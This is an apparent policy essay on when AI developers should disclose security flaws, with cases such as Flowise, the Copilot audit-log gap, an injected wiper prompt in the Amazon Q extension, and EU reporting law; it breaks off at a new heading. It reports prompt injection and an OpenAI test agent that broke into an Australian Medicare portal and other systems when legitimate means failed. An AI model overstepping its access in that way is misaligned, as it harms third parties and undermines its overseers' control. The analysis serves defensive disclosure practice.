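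More than six months later, attackers were trying to exploit the flaw. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that VulnCheck had traced the activity to a single internet address. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* quotes a post in which VulnCheck put the number of Flowise installations on the public internet at 12,000 to 15,000. VulnCheck called this the first exploitation, but it relied on its own network of decoys, and others may have seen attacks earlier.

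The number of installations does not show how many owners ignored the notice. SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs* notes that it is unclear how many were still running a vulnerable version. The evidence is better for Langflow, a similar tool. In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity report that VulnCheck could see hundreds of Langflow servers that were still vulnerable. They also set up vulnerable servers as decoys, and in April 2026 an attacker broke into one through a flaw that VulnCheck had listed as exploited a year before. Because the decoys were vulnerable on purpose, the break-in does not show how many real owners had updated, but it does show that attackers still try year-old flaws.

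People sometimes fail to act because a notice is imprecise. NVD's description of the Flowise flaw mentions only version 3.0.5. SonicWall's *FlowiseAI Custom MCP Node Remote Code Execution (CVE-2025-59528)* gives a wider range, from a patched release of version 2.2.7 up to the fix in 3.0.6. Someone running an older version who read only the NVD description could have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

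IT staff also receive more notices than they can treat as urgent. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft's security update for July 2026 covered 622 flaws, three times the previous record of 206, set the month before. At that volume, it is difficult to follow Anand's advice to install patches immediately rather than at the next monthly maintenance session. Many organisations prioritise flaws that attackers are already exploiting, but lists of those flaws can lag behind the attacks. CIRCL's *KEV Entry CVE-2025-59528* (2026) marked the Flowise flaw as exploited on 10 April and noted that it was not yet in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, so an administrator who waited for that catalogue would have acted late.

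A developer that wants users to act may therefore have to do more than publish once. It can show a warning inside the program, for example, or repeat the notice when attacks begin. A second notice can be useful because owners who put off a routine update in September may install it at once when they hear that attackers are looking for them.

### Actions other than updating

A user whose password or access key has been stolen must replace it, because the thief can still use it from another computer after the user has repaired the software. A machine-generated summary of the Mistral package compromise, which CIRCL (2026) republished, recommends removing the bad versions, clearing stored copies, installing clean versions and then replacing every credential on the affected machine. Credential theft is a danger for AI tools, which often hold keys to a company's other systems. One of the attackers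 who broke into the Langflow decoys installed a program to collect credentials and sent what it found to an outside server.

Sometimes users need to change a setting. UpGuard, a security company, tested around 1,000 Flowise installations on the internet and found that 156 let strangers browse them without logging in. None of the installations that Flowise's makers run had this problem, but people running their own had to find and change the setting themselves.

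Users may also need to check their logs for signs that someone exploited a flaw before they fixed it. To do this, they need to know when the flaw began and what to look for, so a notice that mentions only the new version is not enough. Even with this information, the logs may not show an attack. Another attacker on the Langflow decoys switched off the system's audit records after several weeks, so an owner who looked only at later records would have found nothing suspicious.

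Rechecking past outputs matters more for AI than for most software. Suppose a hosted model misreads the decimal points in some invoices for two weeks. The provider may correct the model within an hour, but the accounts that a bookkeeper prepared in that time are still wrong, and only the bookkeeper knows where the figures went. Faulty code that an agent wrote also stays in the customer's product after the provider fixes the agent. A provider that keeps records of conversations might be able to identify and notify the affected customers. If it deletes those records quickly to protect privacy, it would have to warn everyone.

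When no repair exists, the remaining step is to stop using the product, as people with the retired Gemini CLI had to do.

Several of these steps can be necessary even after a server-side fix, so a flaw in a hosted product can meet the first condition even when users have nothing to install.

### The Copilot audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a hosted assistant that can read a business's files. It is supposed to record each file it opens in an audit log, which the business can use to find out, for example, whether a departing employee took confidential documents. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording it in the log. Korman writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that a user could cause this with a simple request. He had found the flaw by accident while testing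 something else, so he thought many other users had probably triggered it unintentionally too.

Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would reach its servers on 17 August, and customers had nothing to install. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the gap as a missing file name in the log entry and reports a test confirming that Copilot now recorded the files it used.

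Korman asked when the flaw would get a CVE number. According to a message he quotes, Microsoft's security staff replied that fixes receive one "when customers need to take action to stay protected". This is very close to the first condition, although Microsoft was explaining its use of CVE numbers, not stating a general disclosure policy. Korman objected that this contradicted Microsoft's published policy on cloud services. The staff then said instead that they had rated the flaw "important" and that only "critical" flaws qualified. On 14 August Microsoft told him that it had no plans to inform customers either. Microsoft's side of the exchange is known only from Korman's account.

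A later case is consistent with the second explanation. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a critical flaw in the same product that could expose emails and authentication codes. Microsoft patched the flaw, which did receive a CVE number.

Korman accepted that the rating fitted Microsoft's policy but thought the policy was wrong. He argued that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August might have an incomplete log, and that some, such as healthcare companies, rely on the log to meet legal requirements. heise online's *AI assistant* adds that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem in a talk at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Dishonest employees could therefore have known about the gap for a year, while most of the businesses that relied on the log did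 not.

Microsoft's first explanation is right if "action" means only what customers must do to be safe in future. But the server-side fix did not restore the missing log entries. Suppose a hospital had investigated an employee in June 2025 and cleared them because the log showed no sign that they had opened a patient's file. Only the hospital could reopen that investigation, and it had no reason to unless someone told it the log was unreliable. If "action" also includes reviewing past decisions that relied on the log, the flaw met the first condition.

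A warning might have helped customers even if they could not recover the missing entries, although Microsoft could argue that it would have been of little use. Office 365 for IT Pros lists other places where Microsoft stores details of Copilot's activity, including users' mailboxes, but did not test whether they fill the gap. A similar case suggests what customers could have done. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log certain changes to those agents for at least four weeks from late August 2025. Datadog gave the dates, named the missing events and explained how to search other logs for people who had used the tool in that period. Those searches cannot show exactly what someone changed, but they can narrow the list of people to investigate.

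Microsoft could have contacted Copilot's business customers privately, since it has accounts for all of them. With so many recipients, the news would almost certainly have become public, but attackers could no longer use the flaw because Microsoft had already repaired it. However, a private notice would have missed outsiders who had relied on the logs, such as auditors and the opposing side in a lawsuit.

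If the first condition does not cover this case, the second probably does not either. An employee may well have used the gap to read files in secret, but Microsoft and its customers would need the missing log entries to find out.

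## When has a flaw been exploited, and who counts as affected?

The second condition for public disclosure is that someone used the flaw maliciously and that this affected users. A failed attack does not normally meet the condition, and neither does an accident that shows one customer's data to another.

### From demonstration to confirmed harm

The weakest evidence of exploitation is a researcher's demonstration, which shows that an attack is possible but not that any attacker has tried it. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) issued *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) after a security blog described prompt injection in two AWS coding tools.

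Evidence of attempted use is stronger. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attempts to exploit the Flowise flaw, which showed that at least one attacker knew about it and was looking for victims, but not that the attacker had found any.

Successful use means the attacker got the flaw to work. The break-ins on the Langflow decoys were successful and malicious, but they did not meet the second condition because the servers belonged to researchers and had no customers.

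The strongest evidence that a flaw has been exploited is confirmed harm, as when stolen conversations turn up for sale or a customer finds that an attacker has deleted files. A developer should not wait for this, because a customer is affected as soon as an attacker copies their conversations, even if the attacker never uses them for blackmail.

### Deciding whether the use was malicious

A provider can often see what someone did without knowing why. Suppose one account opens fifty other customers' conversations in an evening. The server records would look the same whether the person behind it was a thief, a researcher or a curious teenager.

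A researcher who has permission, stops after proving that the flaw exists and reports it the next morning is not malicious, while someone who copies the conversations and demands payment for deleting them clearly is. In cases between these, a provider should probably presume malice unless it has good evidence of a legitimate test. Otherwise it could avoid publishing a notice by calling every intruder a researcher. This presumption will sometimes lead to an unnecessary notice, but that usually harms users less than a missing one.

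### Three readings of "affected"

In its broadest sense, "affected" covers everyone who uses the faulty product, because the flaw put them all at risk. The word then adds nothing to the condition, since almost every exploited flaw puts someone at risk. The narrowest reading covers only people who can show a loss. That excludes many real victims, because someone whose data an attacker copied may never learn where a later fraud came from.

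Under the most workable reading, an attack affects a user when it reaches the user's data, account, computer or results. That would include a customer whose conversation an attacker opened or who received an answer an attacker had manipulated, but not one who merely had an account the week of the attack.

"Users" is harder to interpret than "affected". When someone jailbreaks a chatbot to write convincing scam emails, the scammer is the only user, and the people who lose money may never have used the chatbot. Read literally, the condition leaves out most of the harm that jailbreaks cause.

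### Why "no evidence of exploitation" can mean little

Companies often announce that they have found no evidence that anyone exploited a flaw. Such a statement can be true even if the company's search would have missed most attacks, so it is more reassuring when the search was likely to find evidence of one. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that someone exploited a flaw. Finding nothing would lower that chance to about 2 percent if the search would catch 90 percent of attacks, but only to about 18 percent if it would catch 10 percent.

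Sometimes the records do not exist. Copilot's audit log had gaps, and the intruder in the Langflow decoy switched off audit logging. A provider may also have promised business customers not to keep their conversations.

Even complete records can be hard to interpret. Ordinary malicious software leaves a file or a piece of code that a scanner can recognise, but a prompt injection may be a single polite sentence. An employee could write a request to send an invoice to a new address, and an attacker could hide an identically worded request in a supplier's email. AWS warned in its October 2025 bulletin that invisible characters could obscure some commands, so a person reading the text on a screen might not notice them.

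To support a claim that nobody exploited a flaw in a hosted model, a provider would have to search several kinds of record:

- what users typed, and the web pages, emails and files that the model read;
- the model's answers, in case they contain another customer's data;
- the actions an agent took, such as opening files, sending messages or contacting outside servers;
- records of who logged in to the provider's own systems.

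The search has to go back to the day the flaw first appeared, which may be months before anyone reported it. Starting from the consequences is often easier. For example, a provider may not be able to recognise every malicious email, but it can list the times its assistant sent a customer's files to an address the customer had never used before.

Searching for evidence that a flaw has been exploited can be an enormous task. After its agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, OpenAI began reviewing its records of training and testing. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used OpenAI's own models and cost more than $500,000 a day. Few developers could afford that, so when a smaller company says it found no evidence, it will usually have searched much less thoroughly.

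If the program runs on customers' machines, the records are there too, and the developer cannot search them. An organisation has the same problem when data it is responsible for leaves its systems. A contractor for an Australian state agency uploaded flood victims' details to ChatGPT, and the agency later said it had no evidence that anyone else had accessed them. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* points out that such access could be hard to monitor because the agency does not control a public AI tool.

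A careful provider would publish the scope of its search along with the result. "We searched all server records from 1 March and found no sign of this attack" is much more informative than "we have no evidence of exploitation", partly because customers can see that the search did not cover February.

### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025 an intruder added instructions to Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant installed as an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. The instructions told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) notes that people had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, although that total covers every version.

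Public reports and AWS's own notices give this sequence:

- **13 July:** The intruder proposed a change to the extension's public code and, by the intruder's own account, received administrator access.
- **17 July:** Amazon released version 1.84.0 with the instructions inside.
- **About 19 July:** Version 1.84.0 stopped being the default download after roughly two days. Amazon withdrew it without an announcement.
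- **23 July, morning:** The technology news site 404 Media broke the story.
- **23 July, evening:** AWS published a security bulletin.
- **25 July:** AWS revised the bulletin.

Before the bulletin appeared, Amazon told reporters it had confirmed that "no customer resources were impacted" and said customers could install the latest version as an added precaution. That evening, AWS told customers they had to update, but it described the incident as an "attempted" code change and said the issue had not affected any end users.

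AWS was much franker in its revised bulletin, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). It acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code to customers, and explained that a syntax error had stopped the code from working. It traced the intrusion to an access key with excessive permissions. It also told customers to remove every copy of version 1.84.0, because the code remained in existing installations, and gave a digital fingerprint for identifying that version.

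Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, objected before the first bulletin that customers had learned of the problem from the press and that Amazon could not know whether the instructions had deleted anything. Under those instructions, the assistant was to record its deletions in a file on the user's own computer, which Amazon could not read. In The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, Kevin McLaughlin argued that an earlier advisory would have let customers check their machines immediately. A former AWS manager told him that the poor communication was arguably a bigger mistake than the malicious code. The Stack reported that AWS also appeared to be deleting public traces of the intruder's activity, which outsiders could have used to check the company's version of events.

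Quinn's objection was sound when he wrote it, but the syntax error largely resolves it. If the code could not have worked, Amazon did not need to search anyone's computer, and anyone who had kept a copy of version 1.84.0 could check the code for the error. If Amazon had published that explanation with its first assurance, customers would have had a reason to believe the assurance.

It is less clear whether the second condition applied. The intruder told 404 Media that the instructions were deliberately defective and that the aim was to see whether Amazon would publicly admit to bad security. Amazon could not rely on that claim, and putting deletion commands on strangers' computers without permission is malicious whatever the person says afterwards. The intruder exploited the weakness in Amazon's release process, but the attack on customers failed. Whether the condition was met therefore depends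 on whether "affected" includes customers who received malicious code that did nothing.

The first condition was met because customers had to remove the faulty version themselves, so Amazon should have published as soon as the corrected version was available, probably about four days earlier than it did. It is unclear exactly when Amazon discovered the problem. AWS credited a report from security researchers, while Quinn believed a reporter's questions had alerted the company.

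### ChatGPT in March 2023: users harmed without an attacker

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March 2023, OpenAI made a change to its servers that triggered a bug in open-source software, and ChatGPT began showing some people the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI took the service offline that day and later found that the bug might also have exposed the payment details of 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers who had been active during a nine-hour period. Another user could have seen their name, email address, payment address, card type and expiry date, and the last four digits of their card number.

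ForkLog's *ChatGPT outage exposed subscribers’ payment information* (2023) reports that OpenAI announced the leak on 24 March, after contacting the people whose payment details might have been exposed. OpenAI had to combine several sources of data to identify them. It believed that very few people's details had reached someone else. It said the same thing might have happened before 20 March, but it had not confirmed any cases.

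Read strictly, the second condition did not apply, because the bug affected users but nobody had exploited it. Whether the first condition applied is doubtful too. OpenAI had repaired its servers and full card numbers had not leaked, so subscribers had no obvious need to replace their cards. They had some reason to be wary of emails that quoted their card details, but that is a weak form of user action. The rule would probably have let OpenAI tell only the affected subscribers.

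That result is odd, because a subscriber whose address appears on a stranger's screen has lost the same privacy whether a thief or a bug put it there. Someone who received another person's details by accident could also have become an attacker a month later by using them for fraud, and OpenAI's records would not have shown it.

### When the victims are outsiders

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers had used its model, Claude, against other organisations. The use was plainly malicious, but the victims need not have been Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic's other customers had no update to install. If "users" means the people who use the developer's product, the rule did not require Anthropic to publish.

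The nature of the flaw is also debatable. If the attackers got past safeguards that should have stopped them, the flaw was in the safeguards. If Claude only did ordinary work that happened to be useful to spies, some developers would say it had no flaw. The UK government's list would cover both cases, since it includes harmful uses that a developer has not yet dealt with.

The targets of such a campaign need a private, detailed warning as soon as the developer can identify them, so they can look for the intruders. A public report helps organisations the developer does not know about, because they can check for the same pattern. But the report may also alert the attackers, so a developer could reasonably warn the known targets first.

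### The Medicare portal: an agent without an attacker

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a weakness in a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

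OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing past tests. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. He told the public on 24 September, Australian time, more than three months after the breach.

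OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, personal information or passwords. OpenAI could search the agent's records, so its statement is stronger than one based on a lack of complaints. The government could not have given the same assurance at first, because its systems had missed the intrusion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

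The incident involved a security weakness in the portal, which Services Australia had to repair, and a flaw in OpenAI's agent, which broke into a computer system when it could not find an answer by legitimate means. Neither flaw fits the second condition easily. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to attack the portal, and Kwon described the breach as accidental, so there was no malice. The agent was internal, so no customer was using it. Services Australia was a victim of the agent but not a user of it.

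OpenAI's customers didn't need to act either, but Services Australia urgently did. The rule's wording would therefore have allowed OpenAI to tell only the agency. OpenAI did roughly that, but only about four weeks after recording the incident. The rule sets no deadline for private warnings. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

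The Australian case was one of many. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. In another incident, its agents targeted a wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It classed the incident as misalignment and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

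On 16 September OpenAI published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Investigators consider whether an incident affected anyone outside the company, which is a broader test than whether it affected users, and they don't need to find a malicious person. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify a third party, have no fixed deadline. An incident like the Medicare breach would probably be one of these, even though outsiders most need to hear quickly about such cases.

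### What to publish while the investigation continues

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had delayed contacting the people concerned because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the company had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". The Australian state agency whose contractor uploaded the flood victims' data also waited more than six months to announce the breach while analysts checked over 12,000 rows of a spreadsheet, because it wanted to contact every victim accurately. It could have announced within days that applicants to the flood programme might be affected, and written to each person later.

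Early notices can be wrong, as Amazon's was. The problem with its first bulletin was that it sounded too certain. AWS could have written that someone had added unauthorised code to version 1.84.0, that customers should remove that version immediately, and that it was still checking whether the code had run. All of that would still have been correct after the revision two days later.

Readers first need to be able to tell whether the notice concerns them. For installed software, they need the version numbers and the dates when each faulty version was available. AWS gave the version but not the dates, which would have helped customers decide which days' activity to check. For a hosted service, readers need the period and the kind of data affected. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT bug did this well. It specified the nine-hour period, listed the exposed details and described the two ways another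 subscriber could have seen them.

Instructions should come next, even if they are provisional. A company that does not yet know whether an attacker took access keys can still advise customers to replace them and explain that this is a precaution. If customers don't need to do anything, the company should tell them, so they don't waste time looking for an update.

The company should then explain how strong its evidence is. "Someone tried to exploit this flaw" and "someone read customers' files" call for very different responses, and a vague phrase such as "security issue" could mean either. The company should also list what it has not yet established. A provider might write: "An attacker read the conversations of at least 40 customers between 3 and 9 May. We have not finished checking April, and we have no records from before 1 April." A customer who discussed a confidential merger in March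 would know that the provider can't rule out a leak.

None of this requires the company to explain how the attack works, which matters if the flaw hasn't been fixed. In the Medicare case, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A developer in that position should agree on an announcement date with the organisation that has to fix the flaw, although a legal deadline may force the developer to publish sooner.

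A private warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described the weakness and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but it went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, adds that the subject did not come up when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September. A phone call to the agency's security team, which OpenAI could have made in August, would have saved at least a day.

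Finally, the company should give a date for the next update and mark what has changed in it. AWS dated the revision of its bulletin but did not point out that it had removed the word "attempted". A customer who had concluded from the first version that nothing had reached their computer would have had to compare the two versions to discover the mistake.

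## What does the law require developers to report, and to whom?

The law rarely requires developers to tell the public about a flaw. Most reporting rules require them to inform a government body, which usually keeps the information confidential, and some also require them to warn the people affected. The main exception is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices. From 11 December 2027, it will require companies to publicly disclose the flaws they fix.

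Legal duties of this kind are fairly new. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) write in *Get Ready* that companies' disclosure of vulnerabilities had been mainly voluntary rather than required by law. The table lists the duties most likely to apply to an AI developer.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who hears | Deadline | Is the public told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: exploited flaw | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited a flaw in a product | National response team, EU cybersecurity agency, affected users | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix is available; none fixed for users | Not necessarily |
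| Cyber Resilience Act: severe incident | A serious threat to the product's security, such as malicious code in an update | Same as above | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month; none fixed for users | If authorities decide so |
| Cyber Resilience Act: fixed flaw (from 11 December 2027) | A security update becomes available | Everyone | When the update is available, with some delay allowed | Yes |
| GDPR | A personal-data breach that may put people at risk | Data protection authority; the people concerned if the risk is high | 72 hours for the authority; "without undue delay" for people | Only if individual contact is impractical |
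| NIS2 | A significant incident at a covered organisation, including many cloud providers | National response team or authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | If authorities decide so |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No general duty |
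| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only in anonymised summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A safety incident involving a frontier model | State Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No general duty |

### Exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

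The Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), contains a close match for the disclosure rule's second condition, that a flaw has been exploited. An introductory passage describes an actively exploited vulnerability as one where a malicious actor used a flaw in a product and caused a security breach "affecting its users or any other natural or legal persons". The passage exempts flaws found through good-faith testing. Unlike the disclosure rule, it also covers victims who never used the product.

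The binding definition is broader still. It requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission, but not that anyone was affected. A break-in on a researcher's decoy server might therefore count, although it would not meet the second condition.

Jailbreaks fit the definition poorly. Someone who jailbreaks an assistant on their own laptop owns the system, so they have the owner's permission. The Act probably wouldn't require the developer to report this, even if the person used the assistant to plan a fraud.

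The deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that someone has exploited the flaw. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, European Commission guidance treats a developer as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The information can come from any source, including a customer's complaint or a news report. But the Act does not require developers to search their older products for signs of an attack, so a developer that keeps poor records may have less to report than a careful one.

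The company then reports in three stages. The form that ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out shows how much it has to reveal at each. (ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.)

- Within 24 hours, an early warning names the company and the product, and lists the EU countries where the product is available if the company knows them.
- Within 72 hours, the company describes the general nature of the flaw and the attack, what it has done about them and what users can do.
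- Within 14 days of a fix or another remedy becoming available, a final report gives the flaw's severity and impact, details of the remedy and any information about the attacker.

A company can therefore meet the first deadline before it understands the flaw. OpenAI waited to understand more before it told Australia about the Medicare breach, and a staged system like this one removes most of the reason to wait.

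These duties began and the reporting platform opened on 11 September 2026, according to *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu. The duties apply to products already on the market, even if the company no longer supports them. If the Act covers Gemini CLI, which Google has retired, Google would still have to report a newly discovered attack on the remaining copies. A company does not have to report exploitation that it knew about before 11 September.

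The company that sells the product under its own name must report the flaw, even if another company wrote the faulty part. For example, if attackers exploit a flaw in an open-source component of a coding agent, the company that sells the agent must report it. It does not have to report a flaw that cannot be exploited in its own agent, for instance because the agent never runs the faulty code. The disclosure rule leaves open which company is responsible, but the reporting law settles this, at least when one company's name is on the product.

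Under the Act, a company that breaks the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### Malicious code in an update

The Act has a separate category for severe incidents, which covers attacks on how a company develops or distributes its product. The European Union gives the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel a company uses to send security updates. The attacks that compromised the Mistral packages and the Amazon Q extension were of this kind.

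The Amazon case left it unclear whether customers were "affected" when they received malicious code that did not work. The Act avoids this problem by treating an incident as severe if it has led, or could lead, to the introduction or execution of malicious code in a product. If the Act had applied in July 2025, Amazon would have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the code, whether or not the code could delete anything.

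For severe incidents the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification, rather than 14 days after a fix.

### What users hear, and when

A developer that learns of an exploited flaw or a severe incident must also inform the affected users and, "where appropriate", all users. If users can limit the damage, the developer must tell them how. This duty covers both parts of the disclosure rule, but it does not always require a public notice. Addleshaw Goddard describes it as a duty to inform users according to risk rather than to disclose publicly.

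The Act suggests publishing information on a website or contacting users directly. A developer that has no contact details for its users must, in practice, inform them publicly.

The lack of a fixed deadline weakens this duty. A developer must warn the authorities within 24 hours but need only tell users in a "timely manner". If the developer takes too long, the national response team can inform users itself, provided this is proportionate and necessary to limit the harm. But the team must first notice the delay, and users who don't know about the problem are unlikely to complain.

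### Who sees the reports

Each report goes to ENISA and to the computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. The main establishment is normally where the company makes most of its decisions about product security. A developer with no office in the EU may report to the country of its authorised representative, its main importer or distributor, or most of its users, in that order.

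The response team passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. It also gives the authorities that enforce product rules the information they need. These bodies do not routinely publish the report. When no fix exists, they may share details of the flaw only with people who need to know.

In exceptional cases, the first team can delay passing a report on, for example because the company expects to have a fix soon. The European Commission adopted further rules on these delays in December 2025, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. Sometimes even ENISA receives only an outline. A company can ask for this if attackers have exploited the flaw in just one EU country, if wider sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or if sharing would create an imminent high risk.

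This caution is understandable, because a central collection of unfixed flaws that attackers already know how to exploit would be very valuable to other attackers. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. But if there is a delay, Spain's response team may not know to protect Spanish hospitals from an attack that its French counterpart already knows about.

The public can still learn about some cases. After consulting the company, the national team can announce an incident or order the company to do so if public awareness is needed to limit a severe incident or deal with an ongoing one, or if disclosure is otherwise in the public interest. Once a fix is available, ENISA adds publicly known flaws to a European database if the company agrees. ENISA also writes a technical report on trends every two years, but this is unlikely to help customers whose assistants are currently vulnerable.

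### Publishing fixed flaws

The rule that begins in December 2027 applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw. Once a security update is available, the company must publicly identify the affected product, describe the flaw, its severity and possible impact, and explain how users can protect themselves. The company doesn't have to explain how to carry out an attack.

This rule is close to the first condition, because a security update usually requires users to install something. It also covers updates that install themselves, so a developer would have to disclose the flaw even if most machines receive the fix automatically. If the Act covers OpenCode, which depends partly on whether its makers earn money from it, fixing a flaw without disclosing it, as they did, would break the rule.

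A company may delay publication "in duly justified cases" if it considers that publishing would create more risk than benefit. The delay can last only until users have had the chance to install the fix, even if some have not installed it. The Act does not specify how long users should be given. A few days would probably be enough for a coding agent that updates itself overnight, while a hospital might need weeks to test a new version.

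The company itself decides, at least at first, whether a delay is justified, so it could be tempted to delay whenever a flaw is embarrassing. However, a separate rule, with no exception for delay, requires security updates to come with messages that give users the relevant information, including any action they need to take. A company could perhaps hold back the technical description for a week, but it would still have to tell people that the update fixes a security problem.

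The publication rule applies to products put on the market before 11 December 2027 only if the company substantially modifies them after that date, so many existing products will be exempt for some time. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, says an update can count as substantial if it changes the product's purpose or significantly alters its security risks. Giving a writing assistant control of the user's computer would probably count, but fixing a single error probably would not. AI companies add features quickly, so their products may come under the rule sooner than most software.

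### Are hosted models covered?

The Act usually does not cover a model that people can reach only through a website. Commission guidance summarised by Orrick limits the Act to products that users download, install or otherwise receive to run on their own systems, which generally excludes software that runs on the provider's computers. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows how the Commission interprets the law.

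Hosted software can still be covered as part of an installed product. The Act includes remote processing if the product would lose one of its functions without it and the product's manufacturer designed the processing software or had it designed. The European Union gives the example of a phone app that relies on a service built by the app's developer. A chatbot's phone app fits this description well, since it can do very little without the model on the provider's servers. The same model could therefore be covered when people use it through the app but not in a browser.

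A company can therefore have a reporting duty for some of its customers and not for others. If attackers today exploited a flaw like the one in Mistral's March advisory on Le Chat, Mistral would have to report it for the installed product. It would probably have no duty under this Act if it offered the chatbot only on its website.

The rules also differ when one company's app uses another company's model. Under the Act, a cloud service is not part of the app if someone else designed it outside the app maker's responsibility. A travel agency that sold an installed booking assistant would be responsible for the assistant, but the developer of the hosted model behind it would not become responsible merely because the agency rented the model.

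It is less clear whether the Act covers open-weight models. The Act defines software as computer code, and it is debatable whether a file of billions of trained numbers qualifies. Even if it does, the Act generally excludes free and open-source software that its makers do not earn money from. A company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services might still be covered. The Commission has suggested that it may publish guidance on how the Act relates to the EU's AI Act, which could help clarify this.

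NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important organisations, can apply to providers of hosted models. It requires medium-sized and larger cloud providers, including those that offer software over the internet, to report significant incidents. The details vary because each EU country puts the directive into its own law. Significant incidents involve serious disruption or damage, so a flaw that let an attacker read one customer's conversation might not qualify.

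### Personal-data breaches need no attacker

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, places reporting duties on controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. Under Article 33, a controller must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high.

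A breach can be accidental, so a bug like ChatGPT's in March 2023 can count even though nobody exploited it. Whether it counts depends on whether strangers may have seen the information and what could happen to the people it describes. For privacy, this is a better test than whether someone has exploited the flaw.

The GDPR's reporting rules cover breaches of personal data, not the flaws themselves. If a researcher shows that a chatbot could reveal customers' conversations but none has leaked, there is no breach to report. A coding agent that deletes a company's source code may do enormous damage, but the GDPR doesn't require a report if the incident doesn't affect personal data. A breach notice explains what happened to the data and what people can do, but it doesn't necessarily identify the flaw, so another company with the same flaw could read it and learn nothing that would help to fix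 it.

The controller usually tells the people affected privately. It does not have to tell them if it had encrypted the data so nobody else could read it, or if it has since removed the high risk. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, as it might for a chatbot that people use without logging in, the controller must instead make a public announcement or do something equally effective.

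A single attack can thus require reports under several laws, with different forms and deadlines. The Commission has proposed a single entry point for all these reports in its Digital Omnibus package. That proposal was still going through the legislative process when Addleshaw Goddard wrote about it, shortly before the September start date.

### Laws written for AI models

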